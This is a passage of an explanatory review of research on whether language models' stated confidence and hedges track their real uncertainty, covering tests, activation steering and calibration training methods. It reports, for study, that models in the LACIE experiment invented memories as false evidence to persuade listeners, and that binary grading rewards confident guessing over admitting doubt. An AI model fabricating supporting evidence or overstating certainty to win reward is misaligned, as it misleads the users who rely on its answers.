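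A direct test would trace each claim from the reasoning to the final answer and separate doubts the model resolved from those it dropped. If the model expresses doubt about Marten's birth year and then finds it in a parish register, the answer can reasonably state the year without a hedge, but if the model picks a year without resolving the doubt, the answer should still express it.

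## Testing whether stated confidence depends on the answer and guides action

A doubt that carries over from the reasoning into the final answer can still be decorative, like an "80% sure" that the model would attach to any answer. Researchers have four ways of checking for this:

- The swap test changes the answer and looks for a change in confidence.
- The sum test adds up the model's confidence in answers that can't all be true.
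- The penalty test raises the cost of mistakes and looks for more abstentions.
- The intervention test alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and looks for changes in its confidence reports or decisions.

Most of these studies use numbers or rating scales, which are easier to compare than sentences. Their results may not apply to hedges expressed in words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number.

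### The swap test

Suppose a tester asks a model how confident it is that "Graz" is the correct answer to "Where was Ilse Marten born?", then asks again with "Linz" and with "Nairobi" in place of "Graz". If the model reports 90% each time, its stated confidence doesn't depend on the answer.

A model whose resampled answers split evenly between Graz and Linz should rate the two towns about equally, so equal ratings aren't always a fault. The test is more informative when the replacement is an answer the model would almost never give, such as Nairobi, or when the tester knows which answer is right.

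In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) ran this test on two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trivia question, they sampled up to 30 answers from the model and removed duplicates. They put each answer after the question and recorded the probability the model gave to every possible confidence rating, such as 0 to 9. They compared the ratings for each pair of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap. The values clustered near 0, so changing the answer usually made little difference to the rating.

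Some pairs would be near 0 even in a well-behaved model, because two wrong answers can be equally unlikely. But the ratings also barely separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.53 for Gemma and 0.56 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. Seo and colleagues also examined the models' attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, and found that the rating drew less on the answer than on the question.

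They concluded that this independence from the answer is a main cause of overconfidence, and devised a fine-tuning method, also called ADVICE, to correct it. They took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This gave about 1,000 examples each for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for a third model, Mistral 7B. Training minimises the sum of four penalties:

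- the usual language-modelling penalty on the right answer, which preserves the model's ability to answer questions
- max(0, 0.6 − *D*), where *D* is the divergence between the ratings for the right and wrong answers
- max(0, 1 − (*r* − *w*)), where *r* and *w* are the model's average confidence in the right and wrong answers, from 0 to 1
- |1 − (*r* + *w*)|, which pushes the two confidences to add up to 1

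The second penalty pushes the ratings apart, but a model could avoid it by being more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The third makes the right answer's rating higher than the wrong answer's.

Suppose Graz is the right answer, and the model gives identical ratings averaging 0.9 to Graz and Linz. The last three penalties are then 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, totaling 2.4. If training lowers the confidence in Linz to 0.1 and the two sets of ratings no longer overlap, the total falls to 0.2. The fourth penalty is exact only when there are two possible answers. If Vienna is also plausible, the model's confidence in Graz and Linz should add up to less than 1.

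The table shows results for trivia questions like those used in training and for exam questions from the MMLU dataset. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trivia | 21.9 | 6.2 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B, exams | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 16.9 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
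| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 26.9 | 8.6 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 32.8 | 14.5 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, exams | 35.3 | 28.7 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

On logic questions, calibration error also fell considerably, for example from 39.1 to 11.9 for Gemma, but AUROC reached only 0.58 to 0.59. The training used letter grades and single digits, but calibration improved for percentages, decimals and the words "low", "medium" and "high" as well. Of these formats, the words are the closest to a hedge.

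The best evidence that ADVICE changed what the confidence ratings depend on is a test in which Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless filler of the same length. Models without ADVICE training still reported high confidence, while the trained models reported much less.

ConfTuner, an earlier method, improves the ratings without contrasting two answers. It trains stated confidence directly on whether answers are correct, and it separated right and wrong answers better than ADVICE for Gemma and Mistral on all three datasets. Models trained with ADVICE may also have learned to trust their usual answer rather than to recognise a correct one, because the right answer in every training pair was the one the model gives at temperature 0.

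### The sum test

Marten was born in only one place, so a model's confidence in different birthplaces shouldn't add up to more than 100%. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes an earlier finding that a model may give answer A with 100% confidence and, when asked again, answer B with 95%. At most one of these answers is right, so the model's accuracy across the two is at most 50%, while its average confidence is 97.5%. This shows that the model is overconfident even if nobody knows the correct answer, which makes the test useful for people as obscure as Marten.

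The answers have to exclude each other, as "Graz" and "Linz" do but "Graz" and "Austria" don't. The tester should also ask about each answer separately, because a model rating a list together can use arithmetic to make the figures add up, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*.

They suggest that a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that the mere appearance of a claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. They add that this may not be strictly irrational, since a question about a particular year could be a hint that the year is right.

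In a test of this explanation, Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, so the total confidence for a question could range from 0 to 10. The total was often above 1 even when the model's own answer was right, but it was higher on average when the answer was wrong. An excessive total is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, as well as a fault in the ratings.

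Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct the ratings by dividing each one by the total whenever the total exceeds 100%. If a model gives Graz 80%, Linz 70% and Vienna 60%, the total is 210%, and the corrected figures are 38%, 33% and 29%. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Averaging the corrected figure with the agreement among resampled answers reduced the error further to 0.097 and raised AUROC to 0.879.

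The correction depends on recognising when candidate answers overlap. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used a second model to discount answers that repeated or were compatible with others. Without this step, the corrected ratings had a calibration error of 0.358, which was higher than the original ratings' error.

Training can also make the totals more coherent. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model trained with a reward for accurate confidence gave totals close to 1 on questions from the dataset it was trained on. But a coherent total doesn't make the ratings informative. A model that gives every town 5%, including Nairobi, may pass the sum test and would still fail the swap test.

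Considering alternatives before rating an answer can also help. Podolak and Verma varied how much DeepSeek-R1-32B could reason before it answered and stated its confidence. On factual questions, allowing about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy hardly changed. A separate model that read only the reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence levels. Podolak and Verma concluded that DeepSeek has no hidden confidence to report and has to write out the alternatives first.

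### The penalty test

The penalty test uses the scoring rule described earlier, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model with confidence *c* answers, its expected score is *c* − *L*(1 − *c*). This is above zero only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 0.8 when *L* is 4. At that penalty, the expected score from answering is 0.5 for a model that is 90% sure and −0.5 for one that is 70% sure, so only the first should answer. If *L* falls to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and both should answer.

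A harsher penalty for wrong answers should affect only whether the model answers, not its stated confidence, because the penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

Wang and colleagues' version of this test, RiskEval, uses penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on questions ranging from school mathematics to a very hard expert exam. As the penalty rose, stated confidence stayed stable, as it should, but the abstention rate also stayed stable. On the expert exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering. Only 19% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference for any of them.

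Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the *L*/(1 + *L*) rule to their stated confidence. They divided scores by 1 + *L* to make results at different penalties comparable. On the expert exam at high penalties, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to just below 0.

On graduate-level science questions, the rule raised every model's score by between 0.02 and 0.16, averaged over all penalties. Even with the rule, none of the ten models scored above 0, which is what a model would get by abstaining every time. The result shows that the models' decisions didn't follow their stated confidence, but not that the confidence could pick out answers worth giving.

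*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models were "effectively penalty-blind" even when the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. Training with such penalties produced models suited to particular levels of risk.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with an equivalent rule that states the threshold directly. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

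Some models also declined to answer a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. A model that follows the rule would do this only if the threshold itself changed its confidence. Such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for one model.

The models also had trouble applying the rule when Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Better confidence estimates alone might therefore not fix their decisions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their answers without being told the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points.

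### The intervention test

Stated confidence and abstention could be correlated only because both depend on how hard a question is. To test whether an internal confidence signal causes either one, researchers change the signal and check whether stated confidence or abstention changes too. In one method, called steering, they average a model's activations over high-confidence cases and separately over low-confidence cases. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which they add to or subtract from the activations while the model processes a new question.

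Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used this and related methods to test whether a model forms its confidence only when asked for a rating or earlier, while processing the answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, followed by a request for a rating, and focused on the line break just after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't contain information about the request that follows.

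- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, but steering at the next token had no effect.
- Replacing the answer's activations with averages from other cases pushed confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of it.
- Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Exchanges between cases with similar confidence had no such effect.
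- Preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer when it wrote the rating had little effect. With a short prompt, preventing it from looking back at the line break changed up to 21% of ratings.

These results suggest that the model forms a confidence signal as it processes the answer and retrieves that signal when asked. The signal contains more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which explained about 10% of the variation in ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and mostly for Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

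Podolak and Verma's conclusion that there is no hidden confidence to report therefore seems too strong, at least for these models. Written reasoning may still improve a weak signal. Gemma 3 27B's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, which leaves room for improvement.

The conflict with *ADVICE* is harder to resolve. Gemma 3 27B is larger and newer than the models Seo and colleagues tested, and it may use the answer more. *ADVICE* also compared different answers to the same question, while Kumaran and colleagues moved activations between different questions, which would work even if the signal mainly reflected how familiar the question was. Removing the answer's content did lower Gemma 3's confidence, so its rating depends on having an intelligible answer, but it might still give Graz and Linz the same rating. Repeating the swap test on Gemma 3 27B would help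 settle this.

### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal confidence also affects what a model does. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain. For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated confidence from the token probabilities in the first round. Each 10-point rise in confidence made the model about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second round. The models also stated their confidence before they had the option to abstain, and this helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for token probabilities.

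Steering Gemma 3 27B's confidence had a large effect on how often it abstained. It abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

However, part of this effect may come from how the researchers chose the steering direction. They compared cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with cases where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore contain some preference about abstaining as well as confidence in the answer, which would make a change in abstention less surprising.

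Kumaran's study of commitment, described earlier, addresses this objection. The steering directions came from activations recorded just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran took the direction linked to stated confidence and removed the part it shared with confidence based on token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction still made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions.

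Across the eight models in that study, stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence based on token probabilities had no such gap on average.

A gap like this can arise without any special link between stated confidence and action. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence passes a threshold, that confidence will predict whether the model answers better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models that don't write out reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. This is good evidence of a separate link to action if token probabilities capture most of what stated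 confidence reflects about correctness.

Gemma 4's activations just after the answer show the same pattern. A simple classifier using these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. A 90% rating for Graz may therefore be good evidence that the model will keep that answer, but much weaker evidence that Marten was born there.

### Why the penalty and steering results can both hold

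*Causal Evidence* found that confidence drives abstention, and RiskEval found that abstention barely changes as penalties rise. As with the commitment study, the two results are compatible if the model's confidence threshold for abstaining stays fixed.

Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 0.25, whatever the penalty. The table compares its decisions about Marten with the ones that would maximise its expected score.

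| Claim | Confidence | Model's decision | Best at *L* = 0.25 | Best at *L* = 0.5 | Best at *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 1.0 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| She was born in Graz | 0.4 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| She was born in 1931 | 0.3 | Answer | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| She was born on 12 March 1931 | 0.1 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

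This model would pass the intervention test, because steering its confidence in the full date to 0.5 would make it answer, but it would fail the penalty test because it makes the same decisions at every penalty.

One result in *Causal Evidence* doesn't fit this pattern. When models were told to abstain below a stated level of confidence, they abstained more often as that level rose, so instructions can change a model's threshold. But the threshold a model uses may still not match the stated one. GPT-4o, for example, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%.

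The models in *Causal Evidence* might have responded because the prompt gave them a threshold, whereas models in RiskEval had to work one out from a penalty. Moon's results suggest this isn't the full explanation, since small models mostly ignored a threshold even when the prompt stated it. Moon also cites a multiple-choice study in which leading models abstained more as penalties grew. The multiple-choice format may therefore matter, perhaps because choosing option 5 is easier than withholding an answer in free text.

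The prompt's wording also affects how often a model abstains. The original prompt in *Causal Evidence* produced few abstentions in Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. A direct comparison of penalty prompts and threshold prompts would use the same models and the same questions for both.

Until models respond reliably, developers can apply the threshold outside the model, so that software enters 1931 in a catalogue only if the model's confidence is high enough given how bad an error would be. They first need to calibrate that confidence on similar questions. When Moon did this at a threshold of 50%, the rule answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. When Moon instead prompted the models to answer or abstain, they answered only 7%, with 82% right, and scored lower overall. But when Moon calibrated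 the rule on general trivia and applied it to questions about more obscure subjects at a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than always abstaining would have.

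## Choosing what stated confidence is rewarded for

A threshold outside the model controls which answers reach the user, but not how the model words them. To change the wording, developers have to change what they reward in training, because ordinary training does little to reward a model for matching its hedges to its answers.

### Why ordinary training separates hedges from answers

Developers often train and test models with right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 0.4 chance of being right that Ilse Marten was born in Graz, giving that answer earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I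 don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

A hedge usually doesn't change the score. If the grader checks only the town, "Graz" and "I'm not sure, but I think Graz" earn the same. Vagueness can lower the score, because a grader may mark "around 1930" wrong when the answer key has "12 March 1931". If it does, a model with a 0.1 chance of getting the full date right scores better on average by guessing it.

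*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports using this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its calibration error was 0.37, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence would get the same figures.

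Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, the rule behind the penalty test. At a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt these targets because a separate test for made-up facts has little effect while most other tests reward guessing. This would encourage models to abstain, but not to hedge accurately, because answers are scored only as right, wrong or "I don't know".

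Human preferences, by contrast, do affect hedging. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of chosen and rejected answers that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones.

These differences are small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse answers. To isolate the wording, Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. An unfinished reply is unusual input, so the gap may be smaller for full answers.

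The same study found that in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, hedges outnumbered expressions of certainty before training on human preferences, and the reverse was true afterwards. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

Standard reward models can also give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, according to a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues cited in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). Leng's team devised two corrections, but neither helped when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested them on trivia questions. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.53 with one correction and 0.54 with the other, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary model.

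Teaching by example has a different weakness. Models seldom express doubt until they are trained on examples of it, so developers write those examples. But the examples are fixed, while the right hedge depends on what the model has learned so far, as Yona and colleagues point out in their 2026 position paper. "I'm not certain, but Marten was born in Graz" suits a model whose answers vary. But if a model reliably gives the correct birthplace, training on that sentence teaches it to express doubt that its answers don't warrant. Gani's fine-tuned models may have picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style in this way.

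### Rewarding agreement with the truth

Developers can reward stated confidence for matching the chance that the answer is correct, for leading readers to accurate beliefs, or for matching the model's own confidence.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* aims at the truth with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and earns:

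reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is called the Brier score, after Brier's 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. The table shows the model's reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.84 − 0.20 = 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
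| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

In general, if the answer's chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right. Small errors in the stated chance reduce the average reward only slightly. For example, stating 0.50 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right reduces it by 0.01.

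The correctness term keeps the model from gaining reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong. If the reward were only the negative squared error, an answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average. The model could instead name Atlantis as Marten's birthplace with a confidence of 0 and earn 0. With the correctness term, the Atlantis answer still earns 0, but the honest answer earns 0.36 on average.

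The logarithmic score, another common measure, can't simply replace the squared error here. It gives ln(confidence) for a right answer and ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited. Adding correctness to this score gives the honest 60% answer an average of −0.07, so answering "Atlantis" again scores higher. An honest answer does better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

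The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The table compares RLCR with right-or-wrong rewards alone and with right-or-wrong rewards plus a second model trained to predict whether each answer is correct.

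| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

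RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, which is too large for a user to treat the model's stated confidence as its actual chance of being right.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward seems to matter more than the analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model with right-or-wrong rewards lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

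Teaching a model by example to analyze its uncertainty can reduce its accuracy. In a variant of RLCR for mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but prevent the Atlantis problem by fixing the model's answer before it rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and rewarding only the rating. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, this reduced calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, with no change in accuracy. Using agreement among resampled answers as the confidence measure gave an AUROC of 0.82 and required several answers per question.

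The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error stayed at about 0.29.

Both methods score the stated number but not the hedging in the prose. A model that writes "Marten was born in Graz" followed by "Confidence: 0.4" would earn the same reward as if it had written "Marten was possibly born in Graz" with the same number. If an app hides the number, the user sees only the flat statement. A single number also can't show that the model is surer of Marten's profession than of her birthplace. Models can express quite different levels of certainty in words and in numbers, so improving the numbers won't necessarily improve the hedges.

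### Rewarding accurate beliefs in the reader

One way to bring the prose into the reward is to score what a reader believes after reading it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, did this with Llama 2 7B:

1. The model writes a paragraph about a topic.
2. A reader uses the paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer.
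3. The model earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

Suppose the chances for Marten's birthplace are 0.4 for Graz, 0.3 for Linz and 0.3 for Vienna. If the paragraph names Graz without hedging, a reader might give Graz 0.95 and the other towns 0.025 each, for an average reward of −2.23. If it lists all three towns with their chances and the reader adopts them, the average reward is −1.09. The method can therefore reward a list of alternatives, which the faithfulness score leaves out.

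People read too slowly for this kind of training, so Band and colleagues used two fine-tuned models as a stand-in reader. One found the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. The model they were training also needed some ability to express confidence before the rewards could improve that ability, so they first fine-tuned it on summaries. Another language model wrote each summary by merging several paragraphs the model being trained had written on the same topic and adding statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared.

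They then tested the results with human readers on trivia questions, and with an automated check of each claim in biographies, which the model hadn't been trained to write.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error | Accuracy of biography claims | Calibration error of biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct facts only | 59.6% | 0.40 | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on summaries | 57.4% | 0.16 | 44.5% | 0.30 |
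| Summaries, then reader-based reward | 60.1% | 0.12 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came with the summaries, and the reader-based reward added less. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy in biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Making less precise claims is reasonable when a model is unsure of the details.

The wording can still mislead. The model's sample biography of Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, includes the words "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who assumed it was one of those two countries would be wrong.

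The experiment also made the reader's task easier than usual. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the model's statements used percentages. They acknowledge that readers may interpret vaguer phrases differently from the model.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) reward wording that leads a listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They had Mistral 7B write ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The same model then played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. They removed the answer itself from each reply, so the model had to judge by the wording.

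The researchers ranked the replies to each question and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected shared the top rank. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last.

With the simulated listener, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Training the model only to prefer right answers raised it to 0.58, so most of the gain depended on the listener.

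In a test with five people, the researchers left out questions a participant already knew the answer to. The reported counts imply that people accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the original model and 17 of 41 from the trained one. They accepted right answers at about the same rate, 31 of 37 from the original and 30 of 37 from the trained model. Some of the improvement may come from refusals, since the trained model gave no answer to 25% of questions in the automated test, compared with 1% for the original.

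Bani-Harouni and colleagues later listed an AUROC on trivia questions of 0.72 for LACIE and 0.86 for their own method, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. LACIE's measures how well a listener's acceptance separates right answers from wrong ones, while theirs measures how well the number the model states does so.

A bigger concern is that listeners find other things convincing too. After training, the model hedged more on wrong answers and added more detail to right ones. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered correctly and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find this tone off-putting.

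They also found that models often invent memories to support an answer, such as having seen a film in the cinema. If the answer is right and the listener accepts it, the reply gets the same top rank as an honest one, so a listener-based reward can encourage models to give false evidence for true answers. Since detail made AI answers more persuasive in Wu's experiment, a trainer who uses this reward should check the supporting claims as well as the answer.

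### Rewarding agreement with the model's own confidence

The methods described so far need an answer key, and they work only as well as the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can ever do this well enough to avoid factual errors by abstaining. They argue that factual accuracy has improved mainly because models encode more facts, rather than because they have become better at identifying which facts they encode.

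Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to show how abstaining can discard correct answers. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, with an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers adjusted the confidence scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining problem would come from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% by abstaining on the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

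The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model no longer answers. About 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. Lowering that share to 5% with the same confidence distributions would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers.

Real models may do better. In Pandey's study, which used multiple-choice questions, a rule of answering only when the reasoning contained no hedges would have had an error rate of about 4%, but it would have kept only about 30% of the correct answers.

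The simulated model would discard fewer correct answers if its confidence better separated them from wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28% of its correct answers to reach the 5% target, and it would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 to discard less than 5% of them. Yona and colleagues found that published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at the 0.86 that *Rewarding Doubt* reached on the kind of trivia questions its model was trained on, the loss of correct answers would be substantial.

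Hedging avoids this loss because the model can still give the doubtful answers. Suppose a model has a calibrated confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers. If it abstains on all of them, users lose about 60 correct answers. If it hedges them suitably, users get those 60 and about 40 wrong ones, all marked as uncertain. Yona and colleagues would count only unhedged errors as hallucinations, and describe a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

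That definition makes the problem look easier than it is. A hedged error is harmless only if the reader takes the hedge seriously, and in the experiments described earlier, people accepted many wrong answers despite the hedges. Checking the doubtful answers also takes time, so some of the burden shifts from the model to its users.

The main practical argument for this target is that it doesn't require an answer key. A developer can compare the wording with the model's own resampled answers, even on a question nobody has settled. But different ways of estimating the model's confidence often disagree, so the developer has to decide which estimate the wording should match.

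A model that can search the web can also use its own confidence to decide when to search and how to weigh the results. It could look up Marten's birthplace, because its answers to that question vary, and skip the search for Linnaeus's birth year, which it answers consistently. If a search result contradicted its first answer, the model could give more weight to whichever was better supported. Yona and colleagues warn that tests of the final answer alone can hide poor decisions about when to search, since a model that searches for everything may still score well.

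### Two objections

Some developers may worry that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that they are concerned with factual questions, not creative writing, and that a hedge can cover just one date or line of code. Evidence from readers partly supports them. "I'm not sure" put Kim's participants off the system but "It's unclear" did not, so users may object more to how a chatbot expresses doubt than to being told about it.

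This reply doesn't remove the pressure against hedging in training. If raters keep marking hedged answers down, a reward model will learn to do the same, and later training may undo hedging that the model learned earlier. Developers who choose this target have to change the preference data too, or at least check that the model still hedges after later training.

A more serious objection is that this target rewards a model for stating errors without a hedge when it is confident in them. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that only better knowledge can fix such errors. These errors may be common, since about a quarter of the wrong answers in their simulation have a confidence above 0.8. A model that expressed that confidence faithfully would present those answers as probably true.

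A reward based on the truth can help with some of these errors by teaching a model how often its answers are correct. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for the profession of each of 100 obscure people. It gives the same answer every time for each person, and 85 of the 100 answers are correct. Training on the truth would push its stated confidence towards 0.85, while training on its own confidence would leave it at 1.0. The 0.85 would be more useful to a user deciding whether to check Marten's profession.

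However, a track record may not hold for other subjects. RLCR, for example, made larger errors on unfamiliar datasets. The truth therefore seems the better target for questions with a reliable answer key. Without one, a developer can train the wording to match the model's own confidence, but should tell users that "I'm confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer again.

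## Training the wording to follow the model's own confidence

To train a model's wording to match its own confidence, a developer can resample the model's answers and use how often they agree as the training label. The developer can then put these labels into fixed training examples, use them to control a change to the model's activations while it writes, or base a reward on them.

### Fine-tuning on answers with matching hedges

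Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use fixed examples. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), aims to change how a model words its answers without changing which answers it gives:

1. Sample ten answers to a question, without lowering the temperature.
2. Estimate the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradict it.
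3. Look up a hedge for that confidence in a table based on research into how people read such phrases.
4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers.

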